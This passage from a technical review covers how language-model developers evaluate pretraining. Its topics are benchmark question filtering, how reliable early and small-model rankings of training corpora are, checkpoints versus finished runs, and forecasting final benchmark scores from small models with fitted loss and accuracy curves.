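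The method has some difficulties with small, early models that these experiments do not settle. The formula does not allow for guessing. It can predict that a weak model will answer almost no hard four-option questions correctly, but the model will get about 25% right by chance, so a few lucky guesses can push θ up. A three-parameter version used in educational testing adds a guessing rate. The 102 reference models were also finished models, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of them could answer all get the same maximum difficulty. Questions that all 102 answered correctly must likewise get the same minimum difficulty, although these are the most useful ones for a model after 20 billion tokens. A developer could refit the parameters on small models and early checkpoints, using the completion format if the test does.

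A single scale can also hide a real decline. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one statistical model across all six benchmarks, the estimated ability of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter language model, rose on TruthfulQA while its accuracy fell. The fit had given most weight to the questions that followed the general trend, so the researchers kept the benchmarks separate.

### Dropping weak questions and subtasks

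A developer can permanently remove questions that add mostly noise, instead of choosing new questions for each checkpoint. The Allen Institute team calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added them in order from highest to lowest. The top 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, using six subtasks instead of the full set raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

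The team suggests that a low ratio may point to poor questions. An independent review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of these subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven would be expected on both lists by chance, and ten or more would appear on both about 8% of the time.

Morai, one of the winning E2LM teams, filtered MMLU question by question. For each question, it calculated how much the probability of the right answer rose from the first checkpoint to the last, averaged over the six competition models. It then kept the half of the questions with the largest gains. According to TII, this raised the competition score from 0.72 to 0.801 with the same margin-based metric.

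Almost all of this gain came from scientific compliance, which rose from about 0.4 to 0.6. Compliance has a weight of 0.4, so this rise added about 0.08 to the total, and smoother curves contributed almost nothing. This is expected, because the six models had trained on the science-rich mixture, and the questions they improved on most are probably the ones the mixture helps with. The filter also tended to remove questions with long answers, because a long answer has a tiny probability, and so a tiny gain, even when the model has learned it. Dividing by length, or using the gain in log-probability per byte, would be fairer.

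Noor, another winning team, first kept questions from subjects such as physics and mathematics and asked a language model to judge the rest, accepting a question only if the model approved it all five times. The team then fitted a straight line to each question's confidence score over the checkpoints and kept only the questions whose line rose.

Question filters that ignored the learning curves did not raise the competition score. Shaikespear removed MMLU questions that text-quality measures rated poorly. A mild version scored 0.729, against 0.731 for the whole test. A strict version removed 61% of the questions and lowered the total to 0.710, because ranking consistency and scientific compliance both fell, while signal quality hardly changed (0.956 against 0.959). So a developer could cut testing by more than half with almost no loss of smoothness, but the test would not be better overall.

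### Questions chosen because they improved

Noor's and Morai's filters are partly circular. If a developer keeps questions because their scores rose across certain checkpoints, the average score on those questions will also rise across those checkpoints, even if the model learned nothing.

Suppose the scores of 1,000 questions vary at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points, over 20 checkpoints. About 500 of the questions will have a rising fitted line by chance. The average score of those 500 will rise by about 6 points over the run, in a nearly straight line with a monotonicity above 0.9. On a new run, the average for the same 500 questions would be flat.

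Scores on many of the questions that Noor and Morai kept probably improved because the models were learning, but we can't tell from the published scores how many. The organisers hid later checkpoints and the web-only model from participants, which protects ranking consistency and part of compliance. But participants could calculate signal quality, half of the total score, from the public checkpoints and choose questions that raised it. The later checkpoints also came from the same runs, and a model that happened to learn a question early will probably still answer it correctly later in that run.

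A proper check needs whole training runs that were not used to choose the questions. With the six competition models, a developer could choose questions using five, calculate signal quality on the sixth, and repeat until each model has been left out once. This takes little extra work once a developer has stored every model's answer probabilities, as Noor did for three of the six. The filtered test should then have higher signal quality than both the full test and a random selection of the same size. Models that share training text may still improve on the same questions, so at least some of the held-out runs should use different text.

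The MMLU subjects need a similar check, because the Allen Institute team used models trained on the same 25 corpora both to choose the subjects and to measure decision accuracy. One could choose the subjects using 12 of the corpora, calculate decision accuracy on the 78 pairs among the other 13, and repeat this with many random splits. Hofmann and colleagues were more careful and estimated the question parameters without any model from the families they tested.

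Another option is to judge questions by how noisy they are across repeated runs, which does not favor questions whose scores rise during training. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses eight public pretraining runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differ only in their random seed. For each question, it measures how much the probability of a right answer varies between the runs at the same checkpoint, then pools this over ten checkpoints. It excluded 36% of the questions, mostly because they were too easy or too hard for the model or hardly varied.

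A filter that keeps only questions with rising scores makes it harder to see a model getting worse. A developer can check for this with a run known to have gone wrong, such as SmolLM3's first attempt, which had faulty starting weights. If the filtered test shows that run improving as smoothly as a healthy one, the filter has removed the questions that would have revealed the problem.

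## Do early rankings of models hold until the end?

A developer who drops the weaker of two models early in training assumes the stronger one would have stayed ahead. That assumption is fairly reliable when comparing collections of training text. About 80% of pairs of collections rank in the same order with small models as with models eight times their size. The assumption is less reliable for mathematics and for models that differ in size, and post-training can also erase a lead.

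### From an early checkpoint to a late one

Early rankings on MMLU-var were reliable at some model sizes but not at others. Yagoubi and colleagues compared a deep and a wide model at each size using ranking consistency, the E2LM measure of whether an early leader stays ahead up to 1 trillion tokens. Consistency was perfect for the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter pairs, but no better than chance (0.51) for the 1-billion pair.

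Based on the published dimensions, the deep model in the 0.5-billion pair has about 50% more weights in its layers than the wide model, while the models in each of the other two pairs are within about 12% of each other. An early ranking is more likely to last when the models differ greatly in size, so the 3-billion pair is better evidence that two similar models can keep their order.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than 47 agreements in a row would suggest, because once two models have settled into a stable order, every later checkpoint repeats it. If the later order were stable but the early test picked the leader of each pair at random, each pair would score 1 or 0, and one test in eight would get a perfect average over the three pairs by luck.

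Six of the 24 benchmarks that the organisers scored have a ranking consistency below 0.5, the level expected by chance. They include GPQA (0.402), the reading test DROP (0.386) and the first version of ANLI (0.319). If the two models being compared were equally good and their order fluctuated at random, an average over about 140 comparisons would rarely fall below 0.4. The lowest scores therefore suggest that at least one pair switched order and stayed switched, although ties may have contributed.

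The score gives a checkpoint at 220 billion tokens the same weight as the final checkpoint, although the models have had little time to change rank by then. This can make early rankings look more stable than they are.

*Signal and Noise* covers more models, one for each of 25 corpora, over a shorter period of training. Smoothing the scores made early rankings agree better with the final one, so some apparent changes in ranking are only noise between checkpoints. But these runs end where the E2LM comparison begins, so they cannot show whether a ranking at 100 billion tokens holds until 1 trillion.

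The final order is uncertain too. The same team repeatedly picked one of the last five checkpoints at random for each 300-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter model and recalculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs ranked in the same order at both sizes. On tests with a low signal-to-noise ratio, decision accuracy depended more on which checkpoints they picked. The models' scores were spread about equally widely on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, but they varied more than twice as much between checkpoints on CommonsenseQA, and its decision accuracy was less consistent.

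### From a small model to a large one

The main evidence on small and large models is the *DataDecide* collection. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora include plain web collections, versions of one collection without its code or mathematics, mixtures of two collections in different proportions, and web text filtered more or less strictly for quality. Every full run used about 100 tokens per parameter, so the 150-million-parameter models trained on 15 billion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion.

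The 150-million-parameter runs ranked about 80% of pairs correctly on an average of ten multiple-choice tests in the completion format. Each of these runs needs about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run, so a developer could try all 25 corpora with about half the computation of one full-size run.

The amount of computation needed varied greatly between tests:

- On ARC-Easy, models that used a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation already gave useful rankings.
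- HellaSwag, WinoGrande and SocialIQA (questions about social situations) gave little information until the trial models reached a certain size, and then improved steadily.
- On BoolQ, only unfinished checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves did better than chance.

When the small models were scored by answer probability, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, HumanEval and MBPP with about 0.01% of the target model's computation. That is roughly the computation needed to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens.

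The table gives the decision accuracy that *Signal and Noise* reports for ranking the corpora by the average score in each domain. The last column uses bits-per-byte for both the small and the large models.

| Domain | 60 million to 1 billion, usual score (%) | 150 million to 1 billion, usual score (%) | 150 million to 1 billion, bits-per-byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and commonsense questions | 70.7 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
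| Mathematics | 42.7 | 42.3 | 88.3 |
| Code | 85.7 | 80.3 | 96.7 |
| All 30 benchmarks | 62.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The 300 pairs come from only 25 corpora, so they are not 300 independent comparisons. If two rankings of n items are unrelated, the standard deviation of Kendall's τ between them is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

which is 0.143 for 25 items, or about 7 percentage points of decision accuracy. Two unrelated rankings would usually agree on between 36% and 64% of pairs. The mathematics figures for the usual score are therefore compatible with pure chance, as is SocialIQA's 55.0%. The apparent drop on code from 85.7% to 80.3% is also too small to mean that 60-million-parameter models are the better guide.

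The two papers report different results on code. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking corpora by how many HumanEval and MBPP problems small models solved was close to chance, whereas *Signal and Noise* reports 74.3% and 68.3% for the same step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. The difference could come from how the papers handle ties, since small models often solve no problems. In both papers, probabilities rank corpora much better on code, so a developer can ignore the solved-problem scores of very small models.

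Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because full-size runs vary too. Suppose two corpora truly differ by 1 point and the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the highest that Magnusson and colleagues found. Training one full-size model on each would identify the better corpus only about 64% of the time, and averaging three runs of each would raise this to 73%. Ranking such a pair wrongly with a small model does little harm, because the corpora are nearly equally good.

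The 80% figure also depends on which corpora are in the set. A model trained on old, lightly filtered web text is easy to tell from one trained on strictly filtered text. A developer choosing between a 50/50 and a 60/40 mixture of two good sources should expect more mistakes. Even the largest models in the collection are small. Nobody has trained 25 models of 32 billion parameters to check whether the same rankings hold at that size, and the cost makes it unlikely anyone will.

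### Curves that cross

Averaging can remove noise, but a ranking can also change because one model starts slowly and improves for longer. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points after 50 billion training tokens, but B gains half a point on A each time the number of tokens doubles. A would still lead by 1 point at 200 billion tokens, the two would tie at 800 billion, and B would be ahead by the end of a 1-trillion-token run.

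Magnusson and colleagues report that the curves in their collection often cross, although true crossings are hard to tell from noise. Ranking corpora at a single small size cannot predict any crossing beyond that size. It still succeeds 80% of the time, so crossings that matter appear to be fairly uncommon among corpora.

Early rankings seem less reliable when models differ in size or training method. Two-token prediction did better than ordinary training after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion. In Qi and colleagues' mathematics results, the 4-billion-parameter model passed the 1-billion-parameter one only after more than 80 billion tokens of web text.

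The reversal matters most when a developer has a fixed amount of computation. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens takes as much computation as training the 4-billion-parameter one on 80 billion. After fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 14.1% on the two mathematics tests and the larger one 11.3%. The smaller model is the right choice with that budget, but the result doesn't show which size to choose for a longer run.

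### From the base model to the post-trained one

Developers usually release post-trained models, so the ranking after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning matters most. The web-text experiment by Qi and colleagues allows a comparison because every model received the same mathematics training and post-training after its web text. The 1-billion-parameter base models' average score on HellaSwag, ARC and similar tests rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, then increased by less than a percentage point between 80 and 160 billion.

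The next table shows how often at least one of 16 answers was right after post-training. The mathematics tests are GSM8K-Platinum and MATH, and the other tests cover code, logic, tables and commonsense.

| Web text in pretraining | Mathematics, fine-tuned (%) | Mathematics, with reinforcement learning (%) | Other tests, fine-tuned (%) | Other tests, with reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
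| 80 billion tokens | 35.1 | 45.4 | 55.7 | 65.3 |
| 160 billion tokens | 34.5 | 45.1 | 55.3 | 64.9 |
| 320 billion tokens | 36.0 | 49.0 | 54.4 | 62.6 |

On the other tests, the model with the most pretraining came last. The gaps are small, and each row is a single run. One of the tests also has yes-or-no questions, which a model that varies its answers will almost always get right at least once in 16 attempts, so part of the decline could be due to the models becoming more consistent. But after reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the majority vote over the 16 answers also fell, from 31.6% at 160 billion tokens to 29.9% at 320 billion.

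Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe a stronger version of this effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They argue that beyond a certain amount of pretraining, a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning makes it forget more of what it knew. If so, a base model can keep improving on the tests used to track it while the assistant built from it gets worse. A developer deciding how long to pretrain a small model should therefore fine-tune a few late checkpoints and test the results rather than rely on the base model's scores.

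The choice of base-model test matters even more. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, mathematical text lowered the base model's general scores, but increasing it from 2 billion to 32 billion tokens raised accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning from about 5% to 12%. Ranking the models by general scores would have given roughly the opposite order to ranking them by mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning. Without any mathematical text, reinforcement learning sometimes left the model worse than fine-tuning alone, so post-training could not make up for what the base model lacked.

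Large leads tend to survive post-training. The paper gives results for five combinations of model size and pretraining length, both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the fine-tuned scores ranged from 11.3% to 22.0%. Nine of the ten pairs kept their order after reinforcement learning, and the pair that swapped had been 0.7 points apart. On the other tests, the fine-tuned scores ranged only from 23.8% to 27.9%, and after reinforcement learning six pairs kept their order, three reversed and one tied.

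Those figures start from fine-tuned models, and the step from base to fine-tuned model is probably less predictable. In the *MaP* experiment with 12 small models, the better of two ways to score the base models put 22.7% of pairs in the wrong order compared with their ranking after fine-tuning. Neither experiment covers large models or post-training for general conversation.

### A checkpoint is not a finished small model

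Qi and colleagues tested whether a checkpoint from a long run can substitute for a model trained separately on the same number of tokens. They trained separate 1-billion-parameter models on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same points of a 160-billion-token run of a model of the same size. They fine-tuned all four models in the same way and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH.

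| Model | General tests before fine-tuning (%) | Level 1, one answer (%) | Level 2, one answer (%) | Level 1, any of 16 (%) | Level 2, any of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, finished run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 1.90 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, finished run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 3.36 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 2.68 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

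On the general tests, the checkpoints were only 0.3 to 0.4 points behind, about a tenth of what a model gained by going from 20 to 40 billion tokens. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the finished 40-billion-token model solved about 211 of the 1,331 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the checkpoint solved about 119.

The checkpoints are also misleading about progress. They solved about 163 problems at 20 billion tokens and 119 at 40 billion, which suggests the model got worse at mathematics, but the finished runs solved almost the same number, 213 and 211. Although each result comes from one run, a developer who had only the checkpoints could easily have suspected a problem in the training data.

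The main suspect is the learning rate. Developers usually start with a high rate, which lets the model learn quickly, and lower it towards zero by the end of the run. A common schedule follows a cosine curve, where t is the number of tokens so far and T the planned total:

learning rate = ½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(πt/T))

On this schedule, the learning rate of a 160-billion-token run is still at 96% of its peak after 20 billion tokens and at 85% after 40 billion. In a run planned for 40 billion tokens, the learning rate is almost zero by then.

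A simplified model with one weight shows why this matters. Let the best value of the weight w be 0 and its loss be hw²/2, where h sets how steeply the loss rises. Each update is based on a small sample of text, so it contains a random error ε with variance σ²:

new w = w − η(hw + ε)

where η is the learning rate. The weight never settles at 0. For small η, it scatters around 0 with a variance of about ησ²/(2h), which adds an average loss of about ησ²/4. Halving the learning rate halves this extra loss, and lowering it to zero slowly enough removes nearly all of it. A real network is far more complicated, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run likewise carries extra error that the end of the schedule would have removed.

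Qi and colleagues also mention that a checkpoint has not seen the repeated data that a complete run includes, and their experiment does not separate the two causes. It also does not explain why performance dropped so much more in mathematics than on the general tests. One plausible reason is that small errors multiply across the steps of a solution.

Magnusson's team seemed to find the opposite. Unfinished checkpoints ranked corpora as well as finished models that had used the same amount of computation. For example, a 300-million-parameter model stopped after about 7 billion of its 30 billion tokens has used as much computation as a finished 150-million-parameter model. But the team compared checkpoints only with others at the same point of the same schedule, so if an unfinished schedule lowers every model's score by about 3 points, their order stays the same. The team also used multiple-choice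 tests, the kind on which Qi's checkpoints were barely behind.

A developer can use checkpoints to compare two data mixtures if both runs have the same length and schedule. Comparing a checkpoint of one mixture with a finished small model of another would mix the effects of the data and the schedule. On the easy MATH problems, the schedule alone changed the score by about 7 points at 40 billion tokens, more than many changes to the data would.

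Checkpoints are also a poor measure of how good a small model could become with a given number of tokens. Measuring that requires giving the small model its own complete run. When this is too expensive, a developer can start a short side run from the checkpoint, lower the learning rate to near zero over a few billion tokens, and test the result. Doing the same for every candidate keeps the comparison fair.

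### When to act on an early ranking

An early ranking is most trustworthy when two models of the same size and training schedule differ only in their training text and are evaluated on a completion-format test such as MMLU or ARC-Easy. The gap should also be large compared with the variation between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and a lead would have to be almost 6 points to be twice that. Scores vary less than this for most training corpora, and a smaller lead can be convincing if it persists across several checkpoints and a second seed.

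Even then, it is safer to use the ranking to discard candidates than to name a winner. At 80% decision accuracy, an average corpus is ranked in the wrong order relative to about five of the other 24, so the top-ranked corpus may well not be the best. The best is unlikely to be near the bottom, though, so the developer can drop the bottom half, train the rest for longer or at a larger size, and rank them again.

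An early ranking should not settle a choice between model sizes, learning-rate schedules or methods that mainly speed up early learning, because their learning curves are the most likely to cross. It is also unreliable when the trailing model is catching up, or when the test differs from the intended use, such as a commonsense test for a model meant to solve mathematics problems. For mathematics, a small model's score should count only once it is clearly above the floor. Bits-per-byte gives a stable order before then, but that order may not carry over to solving problems.

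## Can final scores be forecast from early and small runs?

A developer can use a ranking to choose between two data mixtures, but not to predict whether the finished model will answer 60% or 75% of a test correctly. Developers want a forecast of the final score before they commit to a long run, and again during the run to check that it is on course. Forecasts from small models, using about 1% of the final computation, have come within about 2 points of the actual score on some commonsense and knowledge tests and missed by 10 points on others. Published errors for mathematics and code are often larger.

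### Two fitted curves

The standard method has two steps, because loss changes smoothly as models grow and accuracy does not. A developer trains several small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measures their loss on the test's correct answers, usually in bits-per-byte. The first step fits a curve to these losses:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The developer fits A, B, α, β and E to the small models' losses.

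The second step converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

As a model's loss falls, its score rises from the chance level (low) toward the maximum (high). L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between low and high, and k sets how steep the curve is there. To forecast a large model's score, the developer uses the first curve to predict its loss from its planned size and token count, then uses the second to convert that loss into a score.

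Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, also tried using one formula to predict accuracy directly from model size (N) and the number of training tokens (D), without first predicting the loss. The average error was more than 30 points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small models give

L = 20 / N^0.2 + 60 / D^0.25 + 0.40

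and that the second curve, for a four-option test, has low = 25%, high = 100%, k = 12 and L₀ = 0.70. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens has a loss of 0.82 and scores 39%. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.66, and the forecast is 71.3%.

Suppose the large model's loss turns out to be 0.70. The first step was wrong by only 0.04, or about 6%, but the model scores 62.5%, almost 9 points below the forecast. The table shows the effect of the same error elsewhere on the curve.

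| Part of the curve | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Forecast accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | 0.96 | 1.00 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| Steep middle | 0.66 | 0.70 | 71.3 | 62.5 |
| Near the maximum | 0.36 | 0.40 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

An error in loss that hardly matters at either end of the curve shifts the predicted score by almost 9 points in the middle, where a test best separates models. Real curves differ in steepness. In the fits by Bhagia and colleagues, k is 12.7 for HellaSwag and 4.8 for MMLU, so the same error in loss causes a larger error in the predicted score on HellaSwag.

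Small changes in the first curve matter too. Their fit for MMLU is

L = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45

Raising the first exponent from 0.23 to 0.235, with the second unchanged, lowers the predicted loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 0.02 and raises its predicted accuracy by almost 2 points. Recomputing the forecast from the rounded constants will therefore give a slightly different answer from the team's.

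### Forecasts checked against finished models

An early public forecast of a benchmark score appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company predicted how many HumanEval programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation, and registered the prediction before training finished. It did not go through the loss. For each problem it estimated a pass rate from many attempts, averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, and fitted

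−average log(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is the training computation. If this quantity is 2 for a small model and 1 for a model with 100 times the computation, the formula gives 0.5 after another factor of 100. The corresponding typical pass rates are 14%, 37% and 61%. These are geometric means, which are lower than the ordinary average when problems differ in difficulty.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. It calls its forecast for the third-easiest group very accurate and its forecasts for the other groups almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI gives no numerical error, so the only evidence for this accuracy is a plot. The method also works only for problems that every small model solved at least once.

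The same report shows that extrapolating trends can fail. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier and smaller models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

A year later, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested forecasts on a much larger scale. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. Their loss was the ordinary loss on a held-out set of web pages, not the loss on test answers, and they predicted the average error rate over 17 tests. The second step used an exponential curve instead of an S-shaped one:

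error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

The forecast for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, used about a twentieth of the computation needed to train the model. The relative error was 0.05% for the model trained on the RedPajama collection, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb.

The 0.05% error is partly luck, since it rose to 10.64% when the team left the largest of the small models, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the second fit. Forecasts were much less accurate for single tests than for the average. Depending on the collection, the error was between 26% and 82% on HellaSwag and between 5% and 29% on ARC-Easy. These percentages are relative to the error rate, so if a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a 26% error is about 10 percentage points and an 82% error is about 33.

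Averages are easier to forecast than individual scores because errors on different tests can cancel out. But a developer who wants to know about science cannot use an average dominated by reading and commonsense tests. Gadre and colleagues also kept only tests on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points above chance, which excluded MMLU from the 17. Their average shows that forecasting works for abilities that appear early, but provides little evidence about those that appear later. Even the first step, forecasting the loss, can fail outside the training domain. Forecasts of the loss on code were often far off for models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text.

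*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used much smaller models to forecast the ARC-Challenge score of its flagship Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using up to 10²² arithmetic operations each, and chose the best size at each level of computation. It fitted the relationship between computation and these models' loss on the correct answers, then converted loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The flagship used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest trial. Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

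For the second curve, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had more training than any of the trials. Small models never reach the upper part of the S, so their scores alone often leave its shape there uncertain. Adding Llama 2 solves this, but it assumes that models with different training text and a different tokenizer follow the same curve. The method seems to have worked on ARC-Challenge, but Meta shows only this one benchmark and does not report the forecast error as a number.

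### A ladder of 16 small models

The forecasting test by Bhagia and colleagues is the most informative of the four because they report errors for eight separate benchmarks and used very little computation. They trained models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with separate runs of 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter for each size. These 16 runs had the same design and data mixture as two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Together, the small runs used 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's computation and 1.3% of the larger model's.

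The 7-billion-parameter run had stopped before its learning rate schedule finished, so the team trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate. This made it comparable to the small models, which had finished training. To reduce noise, they averaged the loss over each small model's last five checkpoints. They also added an artificial point to the second curve, at zero loss and 100% accuracy, to keep the fit reasonable where they had no data from the small models.

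All eight tests used the completion format. The table gives the absolute errors, first using the loss on each test's correct answers and then using the loss on general web text from C4.

| Test | 7B, test loss (points) | 13B, test loss (points) | 7B, web loss (points) | 13B, web loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
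| SocialIQA | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Scores on school science tests were the hardest to forecast from the tests' own loss. The first curve overestimated the large models' loss on both ARC tests, so the second underestimated their accuracy. ARC-Easy is still among the best tests for ranking training corpora. This is possible because a forecast that is 10 points too low for every corpus would still rank them correctly.

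Forecasting from loss on general web text nearly removed the ARC errors. Averaged over the eight tests, the errors were 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 with the test's own loss. The team still recommends the test's own loss, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because web loss may forecast poorly in unfamiliar domains. The second reason matters for mathematics and code, where the web-text forecasts by Gadre and colleagues had problems.

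Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It predicted accuracy slightly better in the second step, but the overall forecast was worse because this loss varies within a very narrow range. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, an error of 0.6% in the first step became an error of 2.9% in the final forecast.

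Cutting the small models' total computation further, to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's, raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. For the same total computation, adding larger models to the ladder reduced errors more than training the small ones for longer.

The ladder could not forecast MMLU with the options listed, because the small models scored at chance in that format, so the team used the early part of each large run instead. In both runs, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at chance, then jumped at about the same moment on every test, after roughly 290 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 170 billion for the other. Scores from before and during the jump did not fit an S-shaped curve, but fitting only checkpoints from after the jump gave forecasts within 0.4 points. For the smaller target, however, these checkpoints extended halfway through the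 run, so the developer would have completed half the computation before getting the forecast.

### Errors in mathematics and code

None of the eight tests in the ladder experiment requires the model to write a solution. *Signal and Noise* (2025) extends the method to 30 benchmarks, including some for mathematics and code. The Allen Institute team predicted the results of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Prediction errors are given as percentages of the true values.

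| Benchmark | Error, usual score (%) | Error, bits-per-byte (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD | 7.6 | 27.8 |
| MATH | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| HumanEval | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| MBPP | 23.6 | 1.0 |

If the finished model solved half of GSM8K, an error of 38.6% would mean the forecast was off by about 19 percentage points. Bits-per-byte had a smaller error on 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell most on MBPP, GSM8K and MATH, and barely fell on HumanEval.

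Bits-per-byte is the loss that the first curve predicts, so its column contains only that curve's error. The column for the usual score also includes error from the second curve, which converts loss into the score. On MBPP, the predicted loss was within 1.0% of the actual value, but the predicted pass rate was off by 23.6%, so most of the error came from the conversion. Reporting bits-per-byte instead avoids the conversion but doesn't make it more accurate.

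The second curve is least reliable when the small models solve almost none of the problems, which is the case that matters most for these tests. All the models' points then lie on the flat end of the S, and curves that rise at very different losses can fit them equally well. A developer can add larger, older models, as Meta did, or start with easier problems, but the forecast depends on how well those models or problems match the target.

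A small percentage error in bits-per-byte can also be a large error in progress. If the loss on reference solutions falls from 0.60 in the largest small model to 0.48 in the finished one, an error of 5.9% is 0.028, about a quarter of the improvement. Predicting no change would give an error of 25%, only about four times as large. It is more useful to express the error as a share of the improvement than as a share of the final loss.

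On SQuAD, by contrast, the error was higher for bits-per-byte (27.8%) than for the usual score (7.6%). One likely reason is that a strong model can easily copy the answer from the passage, so its loss is close to zero and a tiny absolute error is a large percentage. The accuracy would also lie on the flat upper part of the curve, where errors in loss have little effect on it.

### How exact a forecast can be shown to be

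The SQuAD figure is uncertain because it seems to depend heavily on how one measures the target. Another table in *Signal and Noise* compares the forecasts with an average over the 13-billion-parameter model's last checkpoints, which lowers the bits-per-byte error on SQuAD to 2.8%. The error on Jeopardy, a quiz test, also falls, from 18.6% to 0.6%. But the error on ARC-Challenge rises from 2.1% to 8.4%, so averaging does not reduce the error on every test.

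Noise in the finished model's score limits what a test of forecasting can show. If the score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, even a forecast that matches its mean exactly will miss a randomly chosen checkpoint by about 1.2 points on average. A method that misses by 0.3 points in one test may therefore be no better than one that misses by 1 point.

Consistent with this, the Allen Institute team found that forecast error across the 30 benchmarks correlated with noise, measured as the variation in the large model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints (R = 0.65). MMLU, SocialIQA, TriviaQA and an extended version of MBPP all had errors of about 2% to 3%, but very different amounts of noise. The team trusts the error figure more when the noise is low, because less of it could be due to luck.

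The two Allen Institute studies also suggest that the error of a single forecast can differ several-fold even with nearly the same data. Both used the same family of small models to forecast the accuracy of the same 13-billion-parameter model. The relative error on MMLU was 0.7% in the first study and 4.3% in the second, and on ARC-Challenge it was 17.5% and 9.7%. The first study averaged each small model's loss over its last five checkpoints, while the second used only the final one, which may explain part of the difference.

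Averaging the small models' checkpoints before fitting helps somewhat. In *Signal and Noise*, it reduced the bits-per-byte prediction error on 20 of 30 benchmarks, and on GSM8K from 7.5% to 3.9%. Averaging the target model's checkpoints makes the comparison steadier but doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Most published forecast errors are based on only one or two finished models.

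### What breaks the extrapolation

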